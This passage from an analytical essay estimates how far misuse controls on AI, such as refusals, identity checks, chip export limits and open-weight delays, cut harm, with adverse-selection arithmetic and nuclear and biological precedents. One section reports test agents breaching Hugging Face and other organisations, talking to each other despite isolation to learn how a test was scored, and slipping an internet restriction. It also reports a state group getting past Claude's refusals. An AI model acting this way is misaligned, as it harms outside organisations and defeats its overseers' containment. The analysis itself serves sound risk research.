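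Kennedy's warning was explicitly about a world where controls failed, so it is an unusually convenient comparison. By 1975 China and India had tested nuclear devices and Israel had almost certainly built some. That makes three new nuclear states instead of 11 to 16, which gives an R of roughly 4 to 5. If the original four count as well, there were seven instead of 15 to 20, and R is between 2 and 3.

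The forecast is the weak point. Moeed Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) reviewed decades of such predictions and found that they tended to overstate how fast nuclear weapons would spread. Many countries that could have built them may never have wanted to, because they were expensive or because an American promise of protection seemed good enough. If only seven or eight countries would have built nuclear weapons without controls, the controls achieved very little.

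The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, commits all but five of its members to do without nuclear weapons. Countries with no interest in these weapons were the most willing to join, so members would have built fewer bombs than other countries even if the treaty had no effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this by accounting for each country's apparent attitude to nuclear weapons before comparing members with non-members. They still found that ratifying the treaty made a country significantly less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is decent evidence that the treaty did something, but attitudes are hard to measure, and any that the correction missed would make the treaty look more effective than it was.

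India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined and then left. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, which helped Pakistan enrich uranium for its bombs. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea for years, until investigators seized a shipment of centrifuge parts on its way to Libya in 2003.

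Yet only one of Khan's three known customers has built nuclear weapons. Libya bought designs and thousands of parts, but it never got a working enrichment plant and gave up the programme in December 2003. Iran has enriched uranium but has not built a bomb. North Korea has built bombs, but it made the first ones with plutonium from its own reactor. Each buyer still needed an industry, raw material and many years of work that inspectors and spies could notice.

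This part of the nuclear record applies least well to AI, because someone who steals model weights needs only a computer to run them. A seller like Khan could turn most of his customers into capable actors within days. Biological attacks are an intermediate case, because an attacker with perfect instructions still has months of laboratory work ahead. The nuclear record supports an R of perhaps 2 to 5 for a control with large known breaches, but nuclear technology is easier to control than software.

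### Which factors an audit could settle

None of this evidence establishes an R of 10 for any control on AI, let alone 100. Direct tests have measured how many hours experts need to defeat safeguards and what share of disguised orders DNA suppliers filled. The nuclear R combines a reliable count with a forecast, and the chip figures are estimates that span more than a tenfold range. The biological risks, the strength of weight protection and the R of trusted access are guesses. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which also converts tests of models into estimates of risk, ends by calling for better underlying evidence.

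Some of the missing numbers would be surprisingly cheap to get.

| Control | Missing number | Audit that would supply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals and filters | Time a novice needs, and how soon attackers give up | Paid novices working for months; police and court records of abandoned plots |
| Identity checks | Share of false applicants admitted | Testers applying under false or borrowed identities |
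| Chip export controls | Share of sold chips that are missing | Visits to a random sample of buyers |
| Weight protection | Chance of theft in a year | Simulated break-ins, including by insiders |
| DNA screening | Share of dangerous orders filled | Regular disguised orders to every supplier |

An auditor can test whether identity checks stop at least nine in ten false applicants by sending about 30 testers. If the checks admitted one in ten, there would be only about a 4% chance that they would stop all 30. Showing that the checks admit fewer than one in a hundred takes about 300 testers, all of whom must be stopped. Likewise, if inspectors pick 300 chips at random from the sales records and find every one, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are missing.

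The testers have to be as resourceful as real attackers, which is difficult when the law forbids them from buying stolen identities. Attackers can also try more than once. A check that admits one false applicant in a hundred has an R of 100 if everyone applies once, but if each attacker can apply 20 times, about 18% get in and R falls to between 5 and 6. An audit should therefore record how many attempts the company allows before it notices that they come from the same person.

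Audits won't help much with weight theft. A company that has detected no theft of its weights in five years may have excellent security, may have attracted no serious thief, or may have missed a theft.

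## Which actors get past the controls

Dividing the number of actors by R gives the right answer only if those who get past a control are no more dangerous than average. They are usually more dangerous, because money, skill and patience help people both get around a restriction and attack successfully. This tendency of controls to stop weak actors more often than strong ones is called adverse selection. The term comes from insurance, where the people most eager to buy cover are often the most likely to claim.

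### The selection multiplier

The selection multiplier, k, measures how strong this effect is:

k = average harm per remaining actor ÷ average harm per actor before the control

If a control cuts the number of actors by a factor of R, but those who remain each do k times the original average harm, expected harm falls by a factor of R / k instead of R. For example, if 400 actors are cut to 40, and each of the 40 does four times the original average harm, expected harm falls by a factor of 2.5. The control then prevents 60% of the expected harm, even though it stops 90% of the actors.

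k is 1 if a control stops people at random, and below 1 if it stops more dangerous people more often. k can't exceed R unless the control provokes new attacks, because at k = R the people it stopped would have done no harm. For a catastrophe that only needs to happen once, the same correction applies to the attack rate λ, with average per-actor risk in place of average harm.

### An estimate from the five attacker tiers

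Anterola and colleagues give enough numbers to calculate k for one control, trusted access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They assume that trusted access cuts exposure by a factor of 1,000 for AT1, the low-skill criminals, but only by a factor of about 11 for AT5, the state-level operators. The table applies each tier's cut to the attempts that AI would add on a public API, which assumes that trusted access reduces exposure by removing attempts.

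| Tier | Added attempts, public API | Average harm per attempt | Cut under trusted access | Attempts left | Harm left ($m a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AT1 | 19,000,000 | $1,400 | 1,000× | 19,000 | 26 |
| AT2 | 350,000 | $66,000 | 200× | 1,750 | 116 |
| AT3 | 7,500 | $2.4m | 111× | 68 | 162 |
| AT4 | 160 | $1.5m | 22× | 7 | 11 |
| AT5 | 1.4 | $6.7m | 11× | 0.1 | 1 |
| All | 19.4 million | $3,500 | | 20,800 | 316 |

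The controls reduce attempts by a factor of about 930 but reduce harm by a factor of only about 215, so k, the ratio of the two, is about 4.3. The average remaining attempt does about $15,200 of harm, compared with $3,500 without the controls. AT3 through AT5 account for 55% of the remaining harm, up from 27%.

Access is only one of the factors in the scalar. Anterola and colleagues assume that about 1% of AT1 attackers would get in, compared with nearly all AT5 attackers, because states can pose as legitimate users. Dividing the scalars by these shares leaves about 0.1 for AT1 and 0.09 for AT5. The other factors therefore cut exposure roughly tenfold for both, and nearly all the selection between them comes from access. If the other factors also cut exposure about tenfold for the tiers in between, access alone reduces attempts and harm by factors of about 93 and 21, and k is still 4.3.

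All these scalars are the authors' priors, so k = 4.3 is an unmeasured estimate. It is fairly stable when the other inputs change. k falls to 3.1 if AT3 attempts succeed 8% of the time instead of 60%, and rises to 5.8 if the added AT4 attempts succeed as often as those of experienced attackers.

The safety-filtered API has a slight selection effect in the opposite direction. Anterola and colleagues assume that filters leave AT1 with 60% of its exposure and AT5 with 45%. Attempts then fall by a factor of 1.67 and harm by a factor of 1.73, so k is 0.97. They don't explain why the filters would reduce AT5's exposure more. One plausible reason is that a request for help breaking into a hardened network is easier to recognise than a fraudulent email, which looks like ordinary business writing. But skilled attackers are better at getting round filters, so the true value of k could easily be above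 1.

### Does k have to grow with R?

A stricter control may select more harshly, so that k offsets much of each gain in R. In the tier table, whether it does depends on which actors the extra strictness affects.

If trusted access became ten times tighter for every tier, attempts would fall 9,300-fold and harm 2,150-fold, so k would still be 4.3. If it became ten times tighter for AT1 alone, R would rise from 930 to about 5,200 and k to 22, but the cut in harm would barely improve, from 215-fold to 232-fold. Halving AT3's exposure instead would hardly change R, because AT3 makes so few attempts, but it would remove a quarter of the remaining harm and lower k to 3.2. A company that judged its programme by the number of attempts it stopped would therefore choose the AT1 change over the AT3 change, even though the AT1 change would reduce harm much less.

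A case with two groups shows how k can rise and then level off. Suppose 990 weak actors would each do $1 million of harm a year, and ten strong actors would each do $100 million.

| Control (illustrative) | Actors left | R | Harm ($m a year) | Cut in harm | k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 1 | 1,990 | 1 | 1 |
| Stops nine in ten weak actors | 109 | 9 | 1,099 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Stops all weak actors | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 50 |
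| Also stops nine of the ten strong ones | 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 50 |

Here k stops growing once the controls have blocked the weak actors, because the average harm per actor can't exceed that of the most dangerous one. The first hundredfold cut in the number of actors halves harm, but the next tenfold cut reduces it tenfold. As with saturation, the small effect of early cuts is a poor guide to the effect of later ones.

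If actors have no clear top tier, k keeps growing. Suppose the share of actors more dangerous than some level x falls as x^(−a), which is a power law, and a control always stops the weakest first. With danger measured from a minimum of 1, the strongest 1/R of actors are those above x = R^(1/a). When a is greater than 1, the average danger of actors above x is x times the average of everyone, so

k = R^(1/a), and harm falls by R^(1 − 1/a)

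With an illustrative a of 2, an R of 100 cuts harm only tenfold, and an R of 10,000 cuts it a hundredfold.

The record of terrorism looks worse than that. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, past studies of attacks with biological and chemical weapons estimated the exponent a at about 0.5, so an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about a third as common. When a is below 1, the deadliest attacks cause nearly all the deaths. If the pattern held up to an illustrative maximum of ten million deaths, the deadliest 1% of attacks would cause about 97% of them. A control that stopped the other 99% of attacks would have an R of 100 and a k of about 97, and would prevent only about 3% of the deaths.

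That is a limiting case, because no real control sorts people so perfectly by how dangerous they are. Even a modest chance of stopping the strongest actors would matter a great deal. A control that stopped 99% of weak attackers and half of the strong ones would roughly halve the deaths. The exponent also describes attacks rather than attackers, and casualties depend on luck as well as the attacker's strength. It comes from attacks that killed far fewer than ten million people.

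### Why weak actors drop out first

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020) offer a reason to expect adverse selection in biology. They ask whether the greater biological risk comes from the many people with few resources or the handful with many. In their model, an attacker must complete a chain of independent steps between wanting to attack and releasing a pathogen. Actors' "power" follows a power law, so there are very many weak actors and very few strong ones. The chance of completing a step follows an S-shaped curve, staying near zero for weak actors, climbing steeply through the middle and levelling off near certainty for strong ones.

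An actor's chance of finishing is the product of its chances at each step, so a weak actor's disadvantage compounds with every step. The next table simplifies the model to two groups, using illustrative numbers. There are 100,000 weak actors with a 20% chance at each step and ten strong actors with an 80% chance.

| Steps in the chain (illustrative) | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors | Weak actors' share |
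| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 1% |
| 7 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 38% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 3 | 800 | 5.1 | 99% |

With seven steps, a successful attack is more likely to come from one of the ten strong actors, even though the weak ones outnumber them ten thousand to one. Removing two steps multiplies the weak actors' successes by 25 and the strong actors' by only 1.6. *Who Should We Fear More* reports the same pattern for the full model, in which an attack would probably come from a powerful actor, but weaker actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest one mostly determines who can succeed.

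AI that makes steps easy shortens the chain, and a control that withholds the AI lengthens it again. In the example, going from five steps back to seven cuts successful attacks about tenfold, from 35 to 3.4, but raises the strong actors' share of them from 9% to 62%. If a strong actor's attack does ten times as much damage as a weak one's, total harm falls only about threefold.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) applies the chain to an AI model that designs proteins. Anyone can download the model's smallest version, while the developer offers the larger ones only through a service with safety filters. The paper argues that the model could make four of the seven steps easier and treats this as effectively shortening the chain, though it acknowledges that these judgements are subjective. Making steps easier can increase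 successes far less than removing them. In the two-group example, raising the weak actors' chance from 20% to 30% on four of the seven steps multiplies their successes by about five, whereas removing those steps would multiply them by 625.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the hardest step in causing a global catastrophe with a newly designed organism is finding out whether it will spread widely enough. Its designers can't calculate this, he says, because spread depends mostly on the environment. They would have to run large, slow and expensive tests, which he thinks is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. Since only well-resourced actors who intend harm could manage that, he wants less effort spent on restricting large numbers of people and more on intelligence work that could spot such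 a programme.

If Montague is right, controls that stop weak actors prevent none of the harm from this kind of attack, and k equals R. His argument covers only new organisms able to cause a global catastrophe, so it doesn't weaken the case for controls against smaller attacks. He estimated how much harder the step is by reasoning rather than measurement. He also says Sandberg and Nelson concluded that weak actors pose most of the danger, but their model gives that result only when the chain is short. Nelson has since said, with Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that the focus on individuals leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, a blog post by Al Mauroni, quotes their article.

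### Who has got through so far

The best-known case of a strong actor getting past an AI company's controls is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said it was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. It also said that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings, which slowed the attackers. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's report gave them no technical evidence to check.

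The group had to get past the model's refusals and Anthropic's ban on users in China. The three Chinese AI companies that Anthropic accused of copying Claude got past the same ban. Both cases took organisation and money, so these are the actors that adverse selection predicts.

Weak actors got through too. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, and that another, who seemed unable to write malicious software without help, had used it to make ransomware for sale. This fits a k near 1 for a public service with filters, where almost anyone can open an account. But the cases can't establish k for any control, because no company has published how many people in each tier tried and failed. Companies also report only the misuse they catch, and the most skilled users are probably the hardest to catch, so public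 cases may understate strong actors' advantage in getting past controls.

Attackers can also be strong in different ways. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes them by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Each control tests only some of these. An identity check is hard for a loner but easy for a gang that owns a real company. A model's refusals may defeat an impatient gang but let through an amateur with months to spare. A developer that uses both controls will stop both the gang and the amateur, so R will be much higher than with either control alone. Those who still get through will be strong in several ways at once, so k will probably be higher too.

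### People who already have access

An access control can't exclude the people it is meant to admit, such as a laboratory's own staff, its vetted customers, and governments that hold the technology lawfully. Suppose 400 outsiders and 20 authorised holders each have a 0.5% chance of a successful attack in a year. A control with an R of 100 against outsiders leaves four of them and all 20 holders, so the number of capable actors falls by a factor of only 17.5, from 420 to 24. Even if the control stopped every outsider, the overall R would be only 21.

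The risk from authorised holders is real. In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council committee later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, restrictions on outsiders would not have prevented the attack.

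With AI, a holder can also cause harm without anyone intending it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part in the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had communicated anyway. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

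Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In September OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got round a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The people running these tests and training runs all had legitimate access, so stricter identity checks would have stopped none of the incidents. Better containment or fewer such tests might have stopped them. Both companies paused some of this work during August and September.

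These incidents add attempts without adding to N, and they cast doubt on the lowest row of the exposure estimates. Anterola and colleagues put the harm from a model kept for internal use at under $10 million a year, counting insider misuse, break-ins and theft of the model but not agents that attack outsiders during a test. They assume that a successful data theft from a large company does $4 million of harm. If each of the four intrusions (one at Hugging Face and three that Anthropic disclosed) had done that much, the total would be $16 million. The actual harm is unknown and could be far lower, since the agents weren't trying to extort anyone. But as companies run more agents with wider access, harm from inside the company could become a large part of the harm that remains under a strict control.

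### When selection helps

How dangerous an actor is depends on both its ability and its willingness to attack. The adverse selection argument accounts only for ability, treating the actors who get past the controls as more dangerous because they are more able. But the strongest actors often have more to lose. Others can retaliate against a government's territory and population, while a suicidal extremist may have nothing that anyone can threaten. A control that stops such extremists therefore removes people whom deterrence can't stop.

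This can push k far below 1. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 loners and ten state programmes could release a dangerous pathogen. Each year one loner in 100 tries, with a 0.1% chance of success. Each state has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and would succeed half the time. Stopping all the loners cuts the number of actors by a factor of 101 and the attack rate by a factor of about 2,000, so k is 0.05. If each state instead had a one-in-100 chance of trying, the same control would cut the attack rate by only a sixth, and k would be 84. k therefore depends heavily on how willing strong actors are to attack, which is harder to measure than their skill.

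Strong actors such as GTG-1002 and the large ransomware gangs have been willing to spy and steal, so k is probably above 1 for most cybercrime. The case for a low k is better for mass-casualty pathogens, since a contagious disease could spread back to the country that released it. The essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* places most of the risk of biological catastrophe with poorly resourced people. Its author thinks many of them would want to cause one if they could, and that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because the technology was out of reach. This favours controls that are hardest for weak actors to pass, such as DNA screening and safeguards on AI models. The essay's view is one person's judgement, though, and the long record of almost no attacks fits equally well with few people wanting to carry them out.

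States can also cause outbreaks they did not intend. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Some groups have been both well-resourced and undeterred. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people in a nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had money, laboratories and trained chemists, so a control that stopped only poor amateurs would not have stopped it.

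## Controls that delay capabilities instead of denying them

Some controls keep an actor out permanently, but many controls on AI work only until someone publishes a model that can do the same things as the restricted one. The number of capable actors then returns to what it would have been without the control, however large R was before. The benefit of such a control depends on how long it lasts, which capabilities it delays and what defenders do in the meantime.

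### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is the level of AI ability at which a given kind of attack becomes feasible for a given kind of actor. A control that weakens attackers' tools helps a great deal if it brings them below this threshold, but little otherwise.

On AISI's hardened simulated network, Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed the attack on a much easier AISI network, The Last Ones. A control that left an attacker with GPT-5.6 Sol instead of Astra would therefore cut the chance of success from nearly 100% to nearly zero against a network like Zero Energy, but would hardly change it against one like The Last Ones. The runs were few and the networks had no human defenders, so these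 percentages don't carry over to real companies, but the contrast between the two networks probably does.

Attackers also have different thresholds. An experienced gang needs less from a model than a beginner does because it can correct the model's mistakes. A control may therefore keep beginners below their threshold while the gang stays above its own, which is one cause of adverse selection.

Capability thresholds are hard to predict. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's performance, such as its score on a test, from its capabilities, the real problems it can solve. Performance tends to rise smoothly as developers spend more on training, but a capability can appear abruptly. The paper adds that most thresholds are in fact steep slopes. A small reduction in an attacker's tools can therefore make a difference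 near the threshold but have almost no effect far above it.

### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

A control that holds attackers below a threshold has to hold back a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues explain this with what they call compute efficiency, the performance that a developer gets for the money it spends on computing. If i is the money, f_h the number of operations that it buys, and f_a the performance that those operations produce, then

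performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Training a model that reaches any fixed score gets cheaper every year, because chips and algorithms both improve. AI chips doubled the operations they delivered per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed score on an image recognition test about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends would halve the cost every six and a half months. The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy did fall about that fast, from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or roughly 3.8-fold a year.

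As efficiency rises, more people can afford any given level of performance (the access effect). Any given budget also buys better performance (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders move ahead while everyone else catches up to the level those spenders used to have.

Pilz and colleagues follow a "Capability X" as it spreads to large investors in computing, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals. To illustrate how long this could take, suppose Capability X costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and the cost then falls by a factor of 3.8 each year.

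| Actor (illustrative) | Training budget | Can train a model with Capability X after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large investor | $100 million | 0 years |
| Smaller company | $5 million | about 2¼ years |
| Individual | $10,000 | about 7 years |

The table assumes that people use only models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues start from the same assumption but then relax it, because developers publish weights, sell access, and sometimes have files stolen. Once one company publishes a model with Capability X, the individual at the bottom of the table has it that day instead of seven years later. The access effect explains why a control on a fixed capability weakens over time, but a single publication can end that control much sooner.

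The performance effect may help defenders. By the time an attacker gets Capability X, the leading developers have better models and could use them to find software flaws before the attacker does. Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why this may fail. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful, so the leaders lose their advantage once attackers reach it. Some fields may also favour the attacker so heavily that a better model doesn't help. For example, a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a worse one.

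Toner uses the same trend to separate two kinds of policy target. Frontier targets concern the most advanced systems at any moment. Those systems always need enormous numbers of chips, so a government can find the few companies that build them. Fixed-capability targets, which include preventing terrorist misuse, concern a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. The number of people to watch for these targets grows every year.

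She illustrates the difference by imagining that nuclear technology had developed the way AI has, with a bomb needing less uranium and less enrichment each year. Inspectors could at first track a few large stockpiles and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. In AI, she says, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

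This is why she thinks chip export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Her uranium comparison is a strong argument against permanently controlling a fixed capability, but a weaker one against controlling it for two or three years. The inspectors in her imaginary world could have stopped before they reached the farmers' fields if someone had used the time to make bombs less dangerous.

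### How much time a higher price buys

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), models how controls that delay access to a capability weaken over time. In the model, each actor compares what a capability is worth to it with what it would cost to get. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having. This widens the gap between the number of actors who want it and the number the authorities are willing to let have it, and the authorities have to police that gap. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy stays the same.

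Sytsma doesn't think collapse is inevitable, because a regime fails only if several conditions hold at once, and policy can influence most of them. How fast enforcement costs grow is especially important. Suppose the number of actors to watch doubles every year and a government can afford ten times its present spending. If spending has to double whenever the number of actors doubles, it reaches that limit after about 3.3 years. If watching four times as many actors costs only twice as much, it takes about 6.6 years. Inspecting everyone's computer is closer to the first case, and checking a few dozen DNA suppliers is closer to the second.

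Export controls and limits on cloud computing raise the price of getting a capability. By Sytsma's reasoning, this mainly affects actors for whom it was only just worth the money. A state that values a hacking model at billions of dollars will pay double, while a small gang may not. The effect is also temporary, because the falling cost eventually cancels the increase:

time bought = log(price multiple) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

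If costs fall 3.8-fold a year, a control that doubles the price delays a capability by about six months, and one that raises the price tenfold delays it by about 21 months. Each further year of delay requires another 3.8-fold increase in the price.

The observed delay is shorter than the gap in computing power would suggest. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. If Chinese companies had to wait for costs to fall 16-fold, they would be about two years behind. The difference may be partly because American companies spread their chips over many models and customers, which makes the gap for any single model smaller. The rest is probably leakage, since Chinese companies rent American chips abroad and some have trained their models on the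 answers of American ones.

Controls can also push people toward channels that society can't monitor. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models users who choose between these channels and ones that society can monitor, and examines when a change in relative prices steers users as intended, achieves little, or makes uncontrolled spread worse. For example, if identity checks on a company's service are slow and intrusive, honest security researchers may switch to a free model that anyone can download. More of them will then improve that model and write tools for it, which criminals can also use.

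Sytsma concludes that the time gained by delay should go into building defences and controlling the other inputs needed to turn a capability into harm. Those inputs may stay scarce after the models become common. Pilz and colleagues make a similar suggestion and give laboratory equipment and DNA synthesis as examples. Hacking has no obvious equivalent, because an attacker needs little besides a computer and a way to collect the money.

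### The adaptation buffer and its limits

Toner wants defenders to prepare during the adaptation buffer, the time before a demonstrated capability spreads. By then they know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Against cyberattacks, they could teach power and water companies what to expect, build the newest models' skills into ordinary security software, and plan the recovery from a large attack. Against biological threats, they could screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, and develop vaccines that work against many germs. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

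She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of capabilities, and to that extent she supports nonproliferation, including the current practice of keeping the newest models private. The other is to start the buffer earlier by recognising dangerous capabilities before they arrive, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps beginners with laboratory work.

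Much of the disagreement over nonproliferation may be about how long it should last. Toner reports that many people who call for it, when pressed, want companies to wait a year or two before publishing new capabilities, and expect AI to advance so fast that a longer delay wouldn't matter. Her own view is close to theirs, but she disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to keep dangerous models from terrorists indefinitely.

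She doesn't claim that the buffer will be long enough. If AI advances very quickly, societies may face several new kinds of attack at once, along with economic and political upheaval, and she is pessimistic about that case. Overhauling security at thousands of old utilities may also be too difficult in the time available. Someone may also find a technique that suddenly makes already-published models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She excludes the risk of people losing control of AI systems more capable than themselves from her argument, because societies have no experience of adapting to that.

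Threats now overlap. In April 2026 AISI reported the first model to complete The Last Ones, which has a weakly defended network, and on 1 December it reported two that had solved Zero Energy, which has a hardened one. The reports came at most eight months apart. If free models trail these models by about half a year, the buffer against the first kind of attack had barely run out when the buffer against the harder kind began.

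### What a delay is worth

The value of a delay depends on how much hardening takes place during it. Suppose someone demonstrates a capability at time zero, and it becomes widely available T years later. Defenders begin hardening at time zero and halve the per-actor risk every H years. At time t, the risk is

p(t) = p₀ × 2^(−t/H)

where p₀ is the risk before any hardening. From time T onwards there are N capable actors. Adding up N × p(t) over all the later years gives

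expected attacks after T = N × p₀ × (H ÷ ln 2) × 2^(−T/H)

Only the last factor depends on the delay. Compared with immediate release, the delay therefore prevents a share of later attacks equal to

share prevented = 1 − 2^(−T/H)

The next table gives this share for several illustrative speeds of hardening.

| Delay | p halves every 6 months | p halves every year | p halves every 3 years | No hardening |
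| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 37% | 21% | 7% | 0% |
| 7 months | 55% | 33% | 13% | 0% |
| 9 months | 65% | 41% | 16% | 0% |
| 12 months | 75% | 50% | 21% | 0% |

If nobody hardens anything during a delay, the same attacks come later, but people still gain extra months of safety. If the danger would end on a fixed date anyway, the delay also prevents the attacks that would have happened in those months. In a dangerous period of ten years, a seven-month delay would prevent about 6% of the attacks.

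A delay also gives defenders no extra time to prepare if they start work only when the capability becomes public. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about the dam that eventually breaks applies here. If a seven-month delay makes defenders feel so safe that they start seven months later than they otherwise would, it only postpones the harm. By the same arithmetic, a reliable forecast that leads defenders to start six months before the first demonstration gives them as much extra time as six more months of control, without restricting anyone.

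The formula overstates the benefit of delay because it assumes that p keeps falling forever. If hardening halves p each year for two years and p then stays at a quarter of its original value, a seven-month delay prevents about 16% of attacks over the ten years after the first demonstration, instead of 33%.

The delay can still help if it leaks. If a tenth of the capable actors get hold of the model during the seven months, perhaps through stolen accounts, the share prevented falls only from 33% to 30%. Extending the delay to a year, with the same leak, raises it to 45%. In this example, a company would gain more from the extra five months than from stopping every leak. But some leaks end the delay altogether, such as when somebody posts the weights online.

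When attacks are frequent, delay may barely reduce the chance of a catastrophe that need happen only once, because that chance saturates near 100%. Suppose immediate release would lead to an average of one successful attack in the first year without hardening, and hardening halves p each year. The chance that an attack ever succeeds is then 76%. A seven-month delay lowers it to 62%, and a one-year delay lowers it to 51%. If the starting rate is ten a year instead, the chance stays above 99% even with a one-year delay, and lowering it to 10% would take a delay of about seven years.

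### How far behind free models are

For misuse, the most important delay is the time until an equally capable open-weight model appears, because nobody can switch off a model that people have downloaded. Researchers measure this lag in several ways, and their latest estimates range from about two to seven months.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The newer figure comes from tests of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2 performed as well in June 2026 as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had in February on 70 separate tasks, such as finding flaws in code, a lag of about four months. The lag was about seven months on simulated networks, where a model has to plan a long attack. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence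 because it comes from fewer scenarios. It also thinks its tests may slightly understate what the open models can do, since nobody had tuned the models for these tasks.

Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reports a similar figure using a later model. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

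On general ability, the best open-weight model is closer to the closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) measures the number of days between a closed model on public sale first reaching a score and a developer publishing the weights of a model with the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Earlier flagships fell in between, with DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days and Kimi K3 at 95.

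By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had reached 93 days because a month had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day each day until such a model is released, then drops. For anyone preparing for a particular attack, the release matters most. Defenders had only 64 days between the first public model at Kimi's level and an open-weight one, though no open-weight model has yet matched Claude Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's ranking in December.

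| Measure | Lag behind closed models |
| --- | --- |
| Raschka, general ability, best open-weight model at release | 64 days |
| Raschka, general ability, best American open-weight model at release | 175 days |
| AI Security Institute, separate hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| AI Security Institute, simulated networks | about 7 months |
| Barry, index of cyber ability | 6–7 months |

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag could grow to nine months. The American government had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies, and Anthropic had strengthened its defences against people who train other models on Claude's answers. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had reportedly put off releases because it was short of chips. A nine-month lag would be good evidence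 that leaky controls can lengthen a delay, but so far it is mostly a forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out that same month only 64 days behind.

If p halves every year, a four-month lag prevents 21% of later attacks and a nine-month lag prevents 41%. So the controls on chips and copying could roughly double the share of later attacks that the delay prevents, without permanently denying anyone the capability.

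All of these figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release. Defenders have more time than this if the developer gives them access before the release.

### Letting defenders go first

Differential access means giving defenders a capability before attackers get it. It uses the same identity checks as other trusted access, but is meant to speed up hardening as well as keep criminals out. If early access doubles the speed of hardening during a seven-month delay, so that p halves every six months instead of every year, p will have fallen by 55% instead of 33% when the capability becomes public.

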